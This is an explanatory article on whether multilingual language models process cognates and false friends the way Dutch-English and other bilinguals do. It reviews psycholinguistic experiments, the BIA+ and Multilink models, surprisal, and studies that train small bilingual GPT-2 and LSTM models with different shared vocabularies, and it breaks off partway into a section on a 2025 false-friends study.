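# Do multilingual language models transfer and switch between languages as human bilinguals do?

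## Bilingual speakers, multilingual models and how they are compared

A bilingual is a person who regularly uses two languages. A multilingual language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text in several languages to predict how a text continues. Both can transfer knowledge of one language to another, and researchers now compare them, often using the same sentences.

A cognate is a word with the same or nearly the same form and meaning in two languages, such as "winter" in Dutch and English. In an experiment that Sybrine Bultena and colleagues published in 2014, native Dutch speakers who had learned English later read English sentences containing either a cognate or a control word. One sentence began "The residents dislike the winter for the …". Its other version replaced "winter" with "prison", which is as long and about as common in English but is not a Dutch word. The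 participants read the cognates faster than the control words. People who know only one language have not shown this advantage. The usual explanation is non-selective activation, meaning that words from both languages become active even when the reader needs only one.

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, gave 22 of these sentence pairs to models that they had trained on Dutch and English text. Because a model has no eye movements to time, they compared the probabilities it assigned to words, checking whether "winter" was more probable than "prison" after the same opening words. How much we can learn about bilingual people from such a result depends on which people and which models are meant, and on how a word's probability relates to reading.

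### Who counts as bilingual

The psycholinguist François Grosjean defines bilinguals by use rather than fluency, as "people who use two or more languages in their everyday life". Older definitions required command of both languages, and many bilinguals hold themselves to that standard. Grosjean (2024), in *The Setting*, recalls interviewing forty English-French bilinguals in Paris for a master's thesis in 1968; half of them said that being bilingual meant speaking both languages equally fluently or without effort. Few people meet that description. Grosjean spoke only French until the age of eight, then went to English-speaking schools, and English became the stronger language as French weakened. French became dominant again during university in Paris, and English did after a later move to the United States. In *Life as a Bilingual*, Grosjean says that about half the world is bilingual by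 the everyday-use definition, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cautions that reliable figures are hard to find.

Researchers most often classify bilinguals by the age at which they learned their languages. Simultaneous bilinguals hear both languages from birth or soon after, while sequential bilinguals are first exposed to the second later, typically after the age of three or four. Studies define "early" and "late" bilinguals less consistently. De Bruin (2019), in *Not All Bilinguals Are the Same*, cites one study that counted people as early bilinguals if they had begun using both languages actively before ten, and another that set the early limit at seven and the late one at thirteen. Someone who started at nine would be early in the first study and fall between the groups in the second. "Started" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a first school lesson, the onset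 of fluency or the beginning of daily use.

Proficiency varies just as much, and researchers often measure it by asking speakers to rate themselves. In one widely used questionnaire, the correlations between people's ratings of their second language and their scores on standardised tests ranged from 0.29 to 0.74, depending on the skill. A single rating also does not show differences between skills. Heritage speakers, who grew up speaking a language at home that the surrounding society does not use, may speak it well but be unable to read it, which rules them out of most reading experiments in that language.

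Bilinguals also differ in how much they code-switch, or use two languages within one conversation or sentence. Some keep their languages apart, using one at home and the other at work. Others use both in the same place but with different people. Still others move freely between languages and use whichever word comes to mind first, which de Bruin describes as dense code-switching. Two people with equal test scores and the same age of learning can therefore have quite different experience of mixed sentences.

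The label "bilingual" is only a rough guide to a person's language experience. Wagner, Bialystok and Grundy (2022), in *What Is a Language?*, cite a review of 186 studies, 31% of which described their participants as bilingual without further qualification. They also asked 528 people to classify themselves and to fill in a detailed questionnaire that scored bilingual experience from 0 to 8. Self-described monolinguals averaged 1.02 and self-described bilinguals 2.8. They report this difference as not statistically significant, which cannot be right given their group sizes and standard deviations, so the labels did carry information. But the standard deviations were above 1 in both groups, so many self-described monolinguals must have had as much experience of a second language as some self-described bilinguals. Some volunteers who had signed up for the laboratory's earlier studies as monolingual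 turned out to speak another language, which they said "does not really count".

Each finding about bilinguals therefore describes a particular group doing a particular task. For example, the people who read "winter" faster were late bilinguals reading in their second language.

### How a language model works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

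During training, the program works through a large body of text and predicts each item from the ones before it. This requires no dictionary, grammar or translations. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that the items that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. The finished model's abilities in Dutch or English come from a very large number of these small adjustments.

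The items are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before training, a separate program called a tokenizer builds a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens, by joining characters that often occur together in sample text. Many words in the languages that dominate the sample become single tokens, while words in other languages are split into pieces. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on inertia and energy, which a tokenizer splits into 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* ("inertia").

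A tokenizer processes strings of characters without information about their language. "Winter" is the same string in a Dutch text and an English text, so it receives the same token in both. So does "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch and is a false friend, a word with the same form but different meanings in the two languages. Dutch and English also share fragments of longer words. Dutch and Chinese use different scripts, so they share little beyond digits, punctuation and the occasional foreign name. Languages with the same alphabet share tokens by default, but experimenters can override this. Škrjanec and colleagues marked words by the language of the sentence, so that a word like "brand" could have either one vocabulary entry or two. They varied this for 2,806 cognates and loan words and 511 false friends.

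Shared tokens matter because each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that first represents it in the model. The numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them. When Dutch and English share a token, training on sentences in either language adjusts the same list. This is one simple route for cross-lingual transfer, the effect of learning in one language on performance in another. Transfer could also happen in the rest of the model, since all its languages normally share everything after the embeddings.

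The model then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers for every token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention, which Millière (2025) explains in *Transformers*. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens (only the earlier ones in a model that predicts the next word), converts the scores into weights, and blends the values in proportion to those weights. So "brand" enters the first layer with the same embedding in a Dutch and in an English sentence, if the vocabulary has one entry for it, but leaves with different numbers because the layer has mixed in values from the neighbouring tokens. GPT-2-small, the design that Škrjanec and colleagues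 used, has 12 such layers. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's numbers. Although the operation is called "attention", Millière notes that findings about the human mind did not directly inspire the design.

### Surprisal and reading time

To set a model's probabilities beside human behaviour, researchers usually convert them into surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | context)

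Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a word that is certain has a surprisal of zero. When a tokenizer splits a word, the surprisals of its parts add up. If the first part has a probability of 1/8 and the second has a probability of 1/4 given the first, the word's surprisal is 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

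There is a theoretical reason for using the logarithm of a word's probability. On one account of reading, people hold many possible interpretations of an unfinished sentence and revise the probability of each as new words arrive. The size of the revision can be shown to equal the new word's surprisal, so reading time should rise linearly with surprisal. On a rival account, readers prepare for likely words in advance, so reading time should depend on the probability itself. It would then hardly matter whether an unexpected word had a chance of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, since the reader could have prepared for neither. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, tested the two accounts on more than 2.2 million data points from six sets of English reading data. Overall, a linear relationship between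 surprisal and reading time fitted best.

The relation between surprisal and reading time also holds in languages other than English. In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used eye-tracking records of people reading matched articles in languages that included Dutch, English, Turkish and Korean. They predicted the time spent on each word from its length and frequency, then tested whether adding surprisal improved the predictions for words held back from the analysis. Surprisal from a multilingual model improved the predictions in all eleven languages. Each extra bit of surprisal was associated with roughly 2 to 4 more milliseconds on the word at first reading, so the step from 3 bits to 6 in the example above would add about 6 to 12 milliseconds.

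These readers were all reading their first language, and a given increase in surprisal may not slow reading by the same amount in a second language. Surprisal is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, at least because the models that predict text best are not the ones whose surprisal best fits reading times, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) discusses. It is still the most common way to connect the two kinds of evidence, since it can be calculated for every word in any sentence that a person can read.

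### Models built for use and models built as experiments

The models that people talk to are massively multilingual. Jurafsky and Martin report 140 languages for Google's Gemini and 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, a Chinese model family. These models learn from trillions of tokens, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions. Testing them is the obvious way to find out what current systems can do with two languages, but it is hard to use them to work out why, since nobody outside the company can rerun the training with less Dutch or with English introduced later.

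Researchers train small bilingual models on exactly two languages and choose the amount, proportions and order of the training data. The Dutch-English study trained each model on about 400 million tokens, three quarters of them Dutch, with the Dutch first in each of two passes through the data. The researchers meant this to imitate someone who grew up with Dutch and learned English later. For a model, "first language" and "second language" refer only to the order in which the languages are presented.

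*Beetle* (Salhan, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection of this sort, with 285 bilingual models and 45 monolingual ones for comparison. The bilingual models have 125 million parameters each and cover 21 first languages, always with English as the second. In one training schedule, the two languages alternate evenly from the start, as in balanced bilingualism. In another, English appears only after 80% of the training, as for a late learner. The smallest training sets hold 100 million tokens. Wilcox and colleagues cite a generous estimate that a child is exposed to 11 million words a year, which would make this roughly nine years of language.

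Experimental models differ from massively multilingual ones in having a known training history, which a researcher can change one element at a time. Size alone does not separate the two kinds, since Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, which Salhan and colleagues used as a point of comparison, has 270 million parameters and is still massively multilingual. The experimental models' history is also limited. A "late bilingual" model is late only in the timing of its text. Salhan and colleagues list interaction, communicative goals, feedback and social context among the things their schedules leave out, and these account for much of the difference between one human bilingual and another.

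### Three senses of "comparable"

Suppose that a model assigns the cognate "winter" a lower surprisal, meaning a higher probability, than "prison". The model then matches the Dutch-English reader in direction, because the reader is faster on the cognate. This match is useful but weak evidence, since a difference between two words can go only one of two ways and many causes unrelated to bilingualism could produce the same direction. For example, "winter" may simply be more frequent than "prison" in English text.

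A stricter test is whether the model shows the effect under the same conditions as people and at a similar relative size. Readers without Dutch do not show the cognate advantage, so a model trained only on English should not show it on these sentences either. If it does, the sentences themselves are the cause. Bilinguals also tend to show more influence from the other language when reading their second language than when reading their first, and a model should reproduce that asymmetry. Sizes have to be compared in relative terms because the model's effect is measured in bits and the human effect in milliseconds. One can compare the ratio of the cognate effect to the word-frequency effect in the model and in people, or the proportion by which the cognate effect shrinks from the second language to the first.

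The most demanding claim is that reader and model are comparable in mechanism, meaning that the same kind of process produces the effect in both. Neither of the weaker matches establishes this. Škrjanec and colleagues separate descriptive adequacy, where a model reproduces the human pattern, from explanatory adequacy, where it does so for the same reason people do. In one version of their model, they used a list to identify cognates and gave only those words a shared embedding. Even if that model's surprisals matched reading times perfectly, this would not show a shared mechanism, because a Dutch child learning English receives no such list. Evidence about mechanism requires other methods, such as altering one component of a model and checking whether the effect disappears. The corresponding experiment is seldom possible in people.

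## How human bilinguals activate both languages when reading one

The Dutch readers' advantage on "winter" might come from extra practice rather than non-selective activation, since a bilingual has seen that spelling in two languages. Researchers call this the cumulative frequency hypothesis. To separate the two explanations, they need cases where the other language interferes with reading, or where it affects reading even though the words on the page do not exist in that language.

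### Cognates, false friends and neighbours

Much of the evidence comes from lexical decision, a task in which people see a string of letters and press a button to show whether it is a word. Dijkstra and van Heuven (2002), in *The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system*, review many of these experiments, most of them with native Dutch speakers who know English. Cognates, words with similar forms and meanings in two languages, can be recognised faster than other words even when their spellings differ. People who knew Dutch, English and French recognised Dutch words like "tomaat" (English "tomato") faster than Dutch words with no English relative, even though Dutch was their first language. For French-Spanish bilinguals, the benefit shrank when the two forms differed by a letter, and its size depended on the position of that letter, with a larger benefit for "texte" (Spanish "texto")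 than for "usuel" (Spanish "usual").

With false friends, the results depend heavily on the task. In one experiment, Dutch-English bilinguals decided whether letter strings were English words. When the strings included only English words and nonwords, participants were as fast on false friends as on ordinary English words. When the experimenters added Dutch words, which required the answer "no", participants became clearly slower on false friends, while their times for ordinary English words barely changed, from 581 to 592 milliseconds. In another experiment, participants had to press a button only when they saw a Dutch word. "List" required a press because it means "trick" in Dutch, although its English meaning is far more common. Participants missed rare Dutch words of this kind about 25% of the time, even though Dutch was their native language.

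Findings on sentence reading are similarly mixed. Libben and Titone (2009) recorded the eye movements of French-English bilinguals reading English sentences with false friends such as "chat", the French word for "cat". The false friends caused interference in the earliest measures, such as the length of the first look at the word. But a 2025 experiment with 32 pairs of Dutch sentences found no significant difference between false friends like "brand" and control words. Škrjanec and colleagues, who used those sentences to test their models, summarise the human findings as showing that false friends either slow reading or leave it unchanged. Their evidence for the cognate advantage includes a 2017 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Lauro and Schwartz.

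A neighbour is a word that differs from another by a single letter, as "cork" and "word" differ from "work". Experiments with neighbours avoid the problem of double exposure because the word being recognised can exist in only one language. Dutch-English bilinguals were slower to recognise an English word when it had many Dutch neighbours, while readers who knew only English showed no such effect. In another experiment, a word appeared for 57 milliseconds before the word to be judged. Proficient French-English bilinguals were slower on "beam" after the French word "beau" than after a word with dissimilar spelling. The average slowdown was 43 milliseconds, compared with 28 when both words came from the same language, as with "real" and "heal".

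### Words that never appear

Other experiments test whether bilinguals activate words they neither see nor hear. In 2003, Marian and Spivey placed a toy shark, a balloon and two other objects in front of Russian-English bilinguals and told them in English to pick up the shark. The participants looked at the balloon, which is *sharik* in Russian, more than at the other two objects. This suggests that the first sounds of "shark" had activated the Russian word. Marian and Spivey had reported similar eye-movement evidence in 1999.

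Thierry and Wu (2007) is a central study in the case for non-selective activation. Chinese-English bilinguals who had learned English late judged whether pairs of English words were related in meaning. Half the pairs had a hidden connection in Chinese. "Train" and "ham", for example, are unrelated in English, but their Chinese translations, *huo che* and *huo tui*, begin with the same syllable. The participants did not notice the connection, and it did not affect their speed or accuracy, but it reduced the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually smaller when the word is easier to process. *Found in translation* (Oppenheim, Wu and Thierry, 2018) puts the reduction at about 1 microvolt, compared with about 2 for a real relation in meaning. The effect also appeared in Chinese speakers reading the translations themselves, but not in English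 speakers who knew no Chinese.

A later study found an effect when the Chinese words overlapped in sound, but not when they overlapped in spelling. Bilinguals in American Sign Language and English also responded faster to pairs of written English words when the corresponding signs resembled each other. *Covert co-activation in bilinguals* (2019) notes that researchers have found activation of both languages in pairs of very different languages. This activation therefore cannot depend entirely on shared letters.

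### From letters to a decision: the BIA+ model

Dijkstra and van Heuven explain such findings with BIA+ (Bilingual Interactive Activation Plus), which extends a computer model they presented in 1998. Its designers decide what each unit, or node, stands for and how strongly it affects the others. Unlike a language model, BIA+ does not learn from text.

The model has one vocabulary for both languages. When a word appears, each of its letters excites every word in either language that has that letter in that position, and inhibits the rest. "Room", which means "cream" in Dutch, fully activates both the English word and the Dutch one. It also partly activates neighbours such as "roof" and the Dutch "boom" ("tree"). Words that the person meets often have higher resting levels of activation. A late bilingual has usually met English words less often than Dutch ones, so the English words start lower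 on average and become active later. Active words inhibit each other, whichever language they belong to, and activate their own sounds and meanings.

False friends have two nodes in this scheme, one for each language. Dijkstra and van Heuven base that choice partly on a task in which people answered "yes" to any word of either language. People took 28 milliseconds longer to respond to false friends that were rare in both languages than to control words. If "room" had a single node that added up its Dutch and English frequencies, responses to false friends should have been especially fast.

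The word-form part of the model takes its architecture and settings from a 1981 model of reading by McClelland and Rumelhart. Time advances in cycles, and in each cycle every word's activation changes according to this rule:

new activation = old activation − decay × (old activation − resting level) + net input × (1 − old activation)

Net input is the excitation a word receives minus the inhibition. The decay term pulls the word back towards its resting level, and the last factor makes it rise more slowly as it approaches the maximum of 1. (If the net input is negative, the distance to the minimum replaces the distance to the maximum.)

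Suppose English "room" has a resting activation of −0.02 and the less common Dutch "room" has one of −0.08 (all numbers here are invented for illustration). The letters give each word an excitation of 0.3 per cycle, and decay is 0.1. Once a word's activation is above zero, it inhibits the other word by 0.2 times that activation. A control word has the same settings as English "room", but no Dutch word shares its spelling.

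| Cycle | English "room" | Dutch "room" | Control word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.020 | −0.080 | −0.020 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.244 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.470 |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0.477 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 0.524 | 0.646 |

In the first cycle there is no inhibition, and English "room" rises to −0.02 + 0.3 × 1.02 = 0.286. In the second, the Dutch word reduces the net input to English "room" by 0.2 × 0.244, or about 0.049, so English "room" falls behind the control word. If recognition requires an activation of 0.55, the control word reaches it in cycle 3 and English "room" in cycle 4, and this delay is the interference effect. Someone looking for Dutch words has more difficulty, because the English reading reaches the threshold first. Dijkstra and van Heuven suggest that recognising one reading may then suppress the other, which would explain why people missed words of their own language.

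Each word also connects to a language node, which identifies the word as Dutch or English. In the 1998 model, an active English node could filter out Dutch words by inhibiting them. In BIA+, the nodes are essentially labels, and their information usually arrives too late to help identify the word. Dijkstra and van Heuven made this change because readers seemed unable to suppress a language even when doing so would have helped them. The presence of the other language also made little difference. Recognition times for the same words, presented in separate Dutch and English blocks or in a mixed list, correlated at 0.98 for Dutch words and 0.99 for English ones.

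A separate task system determines how a person responds to an activated word. It applies the task's rule to the activation levels but cannot change them. This explains why responses to false friends became slow halfway through the experiment. Both readings were active from the start, but the Dutch reading was not linked to the answer "no" until the first Dutch words appeared. After that, the two readings of "room" triggered opposite answers.

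The separation is plausible, but it makes BIA+ hard to refute. Dijkstra and van Heuven described the task system only in words, as they did the parts for sound and meaning. Because no program fixes the task system's behaviour in advance, researchers can attribute almost any difference between two experiments to it.

### What Multilink changes

Dijkstra and colleagues developed a successor, Multilink, as a working program from the start. It includes spelling, sound and meaning, and can simulate translation. *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours* (van Geffen, 2020) describes and extends the 2018 version. Multilink's vocabulary holds about 1,500 Dutch-English word pairs, and the model divides English word frequencies by four to simulate readers whose first language, Dutch, is stronger.

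The model no longer matches letters position by position. It counts the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another, and divides by the length of the longer word:

similarity = 1 − changes ÷ length of the longer word

"Tomaat" becomes "tomato" with two changes, so their similarity is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. This measure lets Multilink compare words of different lengths, which the older position-based scheme could not do. The first version of Multilink left out the inhibition between words that is important in BIA+. Van Geffen restored it, and *Optimizing word retrieval in Multilink across stimulus types and tasks* (2020) lists it among the main additions to version 2.0.

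When asked to translate the Dutch word "room" into English, the program activated two meanings, each of which activated a Dutch and an English pronunciation. All four pronunciations passed the threshold of 0.72, but the English "room" passed it first, although the correct answer was "cream". Inhibition alone did not solve this, so Van Geffen had to add explicit checks that the answer was in the right language and had the right meaning.

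The revised program reproduced reasonably well the results of a 2018 experiment by Randi Goertz, in which Dutch-English bilinguals translated words aloud. When translating into English, they took 1,185 milliseconds on average for false friends and 987 for control words. When translating into Dutch, they took 1,136 and 997. Across 254 words, the program's times correlated with the human ones at 0.54. But van Geffen chose the strength of inhibition to fit these data, and it was 300 times the value that had worked best for lexical decision. The fit is therefore weaker evidence about people than it would be if one setting had worked for both tasks.

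### Context, proficiency and the language being read

A sentence can weaken the effects by favouring one meaning. In Libben and Titone's study, when the sentence strongly suggested the English meaning, false friends interfered less in the later measures of reading, though the first looks at the word were still slow. Hoversten and Traxler (2016), in *A time course analysis of interlingual homograph processing*, found less sign of the other language. Their Spanish-English bilinguals read English sentences with words such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. When the English meaning did not fit, the bilinguals had as much trouble shortly after reaching the word as English monolinguals did, so the Spanish meaning had not helped them. The choice of words may explain part of the difference between the studies. Libben and Titone chose false friends that were more common in French than in English,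 while Hoversten and Traxler's were about equally common in both languages. In BIA+, a more common word has a higher resting level and should interfere more.

An English sentence also seems to block German meanings that bilinguals reach through an English word's spelling, but not those they reach through its German translation. Dijkstra and van Heuven describe an experiment with German-English bilinguals that used the word "gift", which is German for "poison". Seeing "gift" on its own helped the participants recognise "poison" as a word, but seeing it at the end of "The woman gave her friend an expensive gift" did not. The experimenters also tested "court", whose German translation, *Gericht*, can also mean a meal. "Court" helped participants recognise "meal" even after a sentence about a lawyer and a client.

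The better people know the other language, the more it generally influences their reading. Words like "beau" had smaller effects on beginning French-English bilinguals than on advanced ones, and monolinguals showed no effect. Among the speakers of three languages, only those with better French were faster on Dutch words with a French cognate.

The influence of the first language on the second is also easier to find than the reverse. Bobb, Von Holzen and colleagues (2020), in *Co-activation of the L2 during L1 auditory processing*, call the evidence for second-language activation during purely first-language tasks "more tenuous". A 2011 study by Titone and colleagues found that false friends interfered with first-language reading, though less than with second-language reading. The interference in first-language reading was greater for people who had learned their second language early. BIA+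 predicts this asymmetry between the languages. Second-language words become active later, so a reader has often finished with a first-language word before the second language can have much effect. This delay may also explain why the 2025 experiment, in which Dutch speakers read Dutch, found no effect.

### Active now, or left over from learning?

All these interpretations assume that the other language influences the reader at the moment of reading. Costa, Pannunzi and colleagues (2016), in *Do bilinguals automatically activate their native language*, argue that the effect could instead be left over from learning the second language. When a Chinese speaker first learns "train", the word brings *huo che* to mind, which activates the similar-sounding *huo tui*, which activates "ham". Words that are repeatedly active together become linked, so after enough practice "train" and "ham" are directly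 connected within the person's English. This connection can affect the brain's response even if no Chinese word is active any longer.

Costa and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a model of six nodes, three for the English words "train", "ham" and "apple" and three for their Chinese translations. At first, only the Chinese words for "train" and "ham", which are similar, were connected. During training, the program activated an English word together with its translation and strengthened the connections between nodes that were active at the same time. They say they then switched off the influence of Chinese. When they presented "train" again, the model still activated "ham" more than "apple". They suggest that the same process could link "shark" with "balloon" in a Russian speaker's English, and could explain the effects of cognates and false friends in reading.

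This alternative matters for comparisons with language models because training on Dutch could affect a model's English without any Dutch words being active while the model processes English.

Oppenheim and colleagues obtained the code of the six-node model and found that the Chinese half was still active. Costa and colleagues had cut the connections from English to Chinese, but not those from Chinese to English, and the program still activated the Chinese translation directly. With Chinese intact, the difference between "ham" and "apple" was 0.37 standard deviations. It fell to 0.046 when Oppenheim and colleagues cut the connections in both directions and stopped activating the translation.

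They also object to the way the model learns. Its connections can grow stronger but never weaker, so an accidental link between "train" and "ham" is permanent. Most learning models include unlearning, which would remove a link that serves no purpose in English unless active Chinese words kept renewing it. The model also does not represent word meanings, although the participants were judging meaning. In English, "ham" appears with "cheese" and "toast", and those associations should soon outweigh any link to "train". Such a leftover link seems unlikely to produce a brain response half as large as the response to a real relation in meaning.

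The criticism invalidates the simulation as Costa and colleagues ran it, but not the general idea. The 0.046 figure depends on how much random variation the program adds, so it cannot be compared directly with microvolts, and a better model might preserve a stronger trace. Some of the other evidence is also less decisive than it looks. "Beau" slows the recognition of "beam" only if French words can become active during an English task, but participants in that experiment had just been shown a French word, however briefly. Oppenheim and colleagues point out that the effect of Dutch neighbours is harder to explain away. If Dutch were disconnected, Dutch words could not compete with an English word that resembles them, and a link between two English words would not produce that competition.

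Costa and colleagues replied in 2019 with *Does Bilingualism Alter Lexical Structure?*. Their original paper had already proposed testing the learning account on people who no longer regularly use their first language. Without regular use, the links that the first language left in the second should gradually fade, and "train" should stop affecting "ham".

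## Cognates and false friends in language models

Language models are well suited to testing the learning account because researchers can count how often each word appeared in a model's training data in each language. *Can learning explain cognate effects in bilingual comprehension and production?* by Winther, Matusevych and Pickering applies the account to cognates. The simplest form of the account, the cumulative frequency hypothesis, attributes the advantage on "winter" to extra practice. If so, a model that learns only from text should show the cognate advantage too. If only familiarity with the spelling matters, false friends should also benefit.

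### Four vocabularies for Dutch and English

Škrjanec and colleagues tested this with four GPT-2-small models trained on the same Dutch and English text. About half of the 400 million tokens came from Wikipedia, and the rest from subtitles, TED talks and web pages. The models differed in which words had a single embedding for both languages. In the first model, these were all the word forms that occur in both languages. In the second, they were only cognates and loan words, and in the third, only false friends. The fourth kept the two languages' embeddings almost completely separate. All four models shared embeddings for punctuation and names.

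The second and third models differ from the fourth only in lacking duplicate entries for the words they share. The first has over 67,000 fewer entries than the fourth's 144,681 because it also merges thousands of word fragments. The last three models can therefore be compared directly, but the first differs from them in many other ways.

Škrjanec and colleagues then calculated surprisal for the test words in the 22 pairs of English sentences with cognates and the 32 pairs of Dutch sentences with false friends. They expected lower surprisal for cognates than for control words, and higher surprisal for false friends.

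| What the two languages share | Cognates compared with controls | False friends compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Every identical form | Lower surprisal | Lower surprisal |
| Cognates and loan words | Lower surprisal | No reliable difference |
| False friends | No reliable difference | Lower surprisal |
| Names and punctuation only | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| *Human readers* | *Faster reading* | *No reliable difference* |

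Words with a shared embedding were easier to predict, whether or not they meant the same thing in both languages. False friends were no harder to predict than the controls with any vocabulary.

### "Winter" and "prison", "brand" and "kogel"

GPT-2 predicts the word after "The residents dislike the" by comparing its final layer's output with each candidate's embedding, the same list of numbers that represents the word in the input. When "winter" has one vocabulary entry for both languages, every Dutch sentence containing it adjusts the embedding that the model later uses to predict it in English. When it has two entries, the English one loses this extra training. The model can learn "prison" only from the English quarter of the text, because the Dutch word is *gevangenis*.

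In the two models that shared cognates, the average advantage was about 1 bit, making a cognate about twice as probable as its control word. This assumes that Škrjanec and colleagues coded the word types as in their first analysis.

One of the Dutch false-friend sentences begins "De beelden van de brand zullen hen …" ("The images of the fire will … them"), and its control version replaces "brand" with "kogel" ("bullet"). A reader who also activates the English meaning of "brand" has to resolve a conflict between the two meanings. But in the models that shared false friends across the two languages, these words had an advantage of roughly 2.6 bits, making them about six times as probable as the controls. English sentences about commercial brands had apparently made "brand" more likely in a Dutch sentence about a fire.

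One explanation Škrjanec and colleagues offer is that, after an opening with few clues to the next word, surprisal mostly reflects how well the model predicts a word's form. The model can assign "brand" a high probability without selecting a meaning, whereas a person reading the sentence has to understand it. They also suggest that the models were trained on too little English to learn the English meanings properly, in which case those meanings would cause little interference.

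The order of training may have contributed too. Each pass through the data ended with 100 million tokens of English, after which the models predicted Dutch noticeably worse. That English text contained "brand" but not "kogel", so part of the gap could come from the models forgetting words that exist only in Dutch.

To see how much frequency explains, Škrjanec and colleagues added each word's frequency in the training text to their statistical analysis. Adding Dutch frequency alone barely changed the advantage for false friends. Adding English frequency as well cut it to about half its original size, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Seeing a word in English had therefore helped the models predict it in Dutch, as the cumulative frequency hypothesis requires.

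The cognate results are harder to interpret. With English frequency alone controlled for, the cognate advantage was no longer significant, and Dutch frequency explained nothing further. But the analysis could hardly have separated the two frequencies. Cognates that are common in English tend to be common in Dutch, and the control words never occur in Dutch, so Dutch frequency largely duplicates the distinction between cognates and controls. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a hypothesis about exposure to both languages than it seems.

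The comparison between vocabularies is better evidence. The model with almost no shared vocabulary was given the same English text but showed no reliable cognate advantage. However, Škrjanec and colleagues trained each model only once and used only 22 sentence pairs. Also, a significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in the other do not prove that the two models differ.

### Why the human-like vocabulary explains little

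Only the model that shared cognates but not false friends reproduced the human pattern in the table. Half of that pattern is a null result. The false-friend sentences come from Merit Huisman's master's thesis, *The role of phonology on recognising interlingual homographs in L1 sentence context* (2025), which found no significant difference for false friends that also sound the same in both languages. A model can match that finding by showing no effect, and one that had never seen any English might well do so. Some other experiments have found that false friends slow readers down, but none of the four models showed a similar effect.

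The other half of the match depends on the researchers' list of cognates, so the model did not have to learn the difference between cognates and false friends. The model that shared every identical form across the languages did not have this list, and both kinds of word became easier for it.

Once "brand" has separate Dutch and English entries, the language model's input no longer indicates that the two words have the same spelling. BIA+ also gives false friends two entries, as Škrjanec and colleagues point out, but there the written letters activate both.

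Škrjanec and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned the difference in meaning. For each test word, they took 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences from the training data, averaged the model's final-layer numbers for the word in each language, and measured how similar the two averages were. A model that distinguished the meanings should have produced similar averages for the cognate "winter" and dissimilar ones for the false friend "brand". Instead, for both kinds of word, the averages were more alike when the two languages shared a vocabulary entry than when they had separate ones. The words before the test word produced dissimilar averages in all four models, so even the model that shared every form largely kept Dutch and English contexts apart.

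### Which training schedules produce a cognate effect

Škrjanec and colleagues chose a training schedule that had already produced a cognate effect in an earlier study. Winther, Matusevych and Pickering (2021), in *Cumulative Frequency Can Explain Cognate Facilitation in Language Models*, compared six schedules and found the effect with only two. They used LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They trained the models on Wikipedia text in English and either Dutch or Norwegian. They also trained each model five times from different random starting points, which Škrjanec and colleagues did not do.

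The schedules varied in three ways:

- The first language supplied either half or three quarters of the bilingual text.
- Its sentences came before the English ones in each pass, or the two were shuffled together.
- Some models had a head start of 30 passes through first-language text alone.

The test used 21 sentence pairs from Bultena and colleagues' Dutch-English experiment and 28 from a Norwegian-English one. A model trained only on English showed no cognate advantage on either set, so the sentences themselves did not favour the cognates.

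Both successful schedules used three quarters first-language text. One put the first language first in every pass, and the other gave the model the head start and then trained it on shuffled text. The estimated cognate advantage was between 1.2 and 1.8 bits. When Winther and colleagues added each word's total frequency across both languages to the analysis, that frequency predicted surprisal and cognate status no longer did.

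However, word frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Another model read the same proportions of text in shuffled order, without a head start. Its word frequencies were identical to those of the first successful model, but it showed no cognate effect. The two models differed in how well they had learned English. Winther and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. On new English text, the successful model had a perplexity above 145, while all the others were below 100. Across the training schedules, models that had learned English less well showed a larger cognate advantage.

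This fits the hypothesis in a modified form. Extra encounters with "winter" in Dutch help most when the model has learned its English words poorly. As it learns more English, the gap between "winter" and "prison" closes. Winther and colleagues see a parallel in people, since several studies have found a larger cognate advantage in less proficient readers of a second language.

They also consider the objection that the effect is an artefact of insufficient English. The objection has some force, because the model that read its first language first in every pass did not improve in English with further training, and human late learners do not usually stall in that way. They answer that models need far more text than people to learn a language, so the same amount of exposure teaches a model less than it teaches a person. Direct human evidence would help, but Ruben Doorenbos notes in a thesis on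 the question that only a few studies have examined how cumulative frequency affects cognate reading.

### Does sharing false friends harm a model?

Shared false friends might still hurt a model's performance on practical tasks, even if they have low surprisal. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 models of about the same size on much more text, 6.6 billion tokens each. They paired English with six other languages and gave each pair four vocabularies, a design that inspired the four Dutch-English vocabularies.

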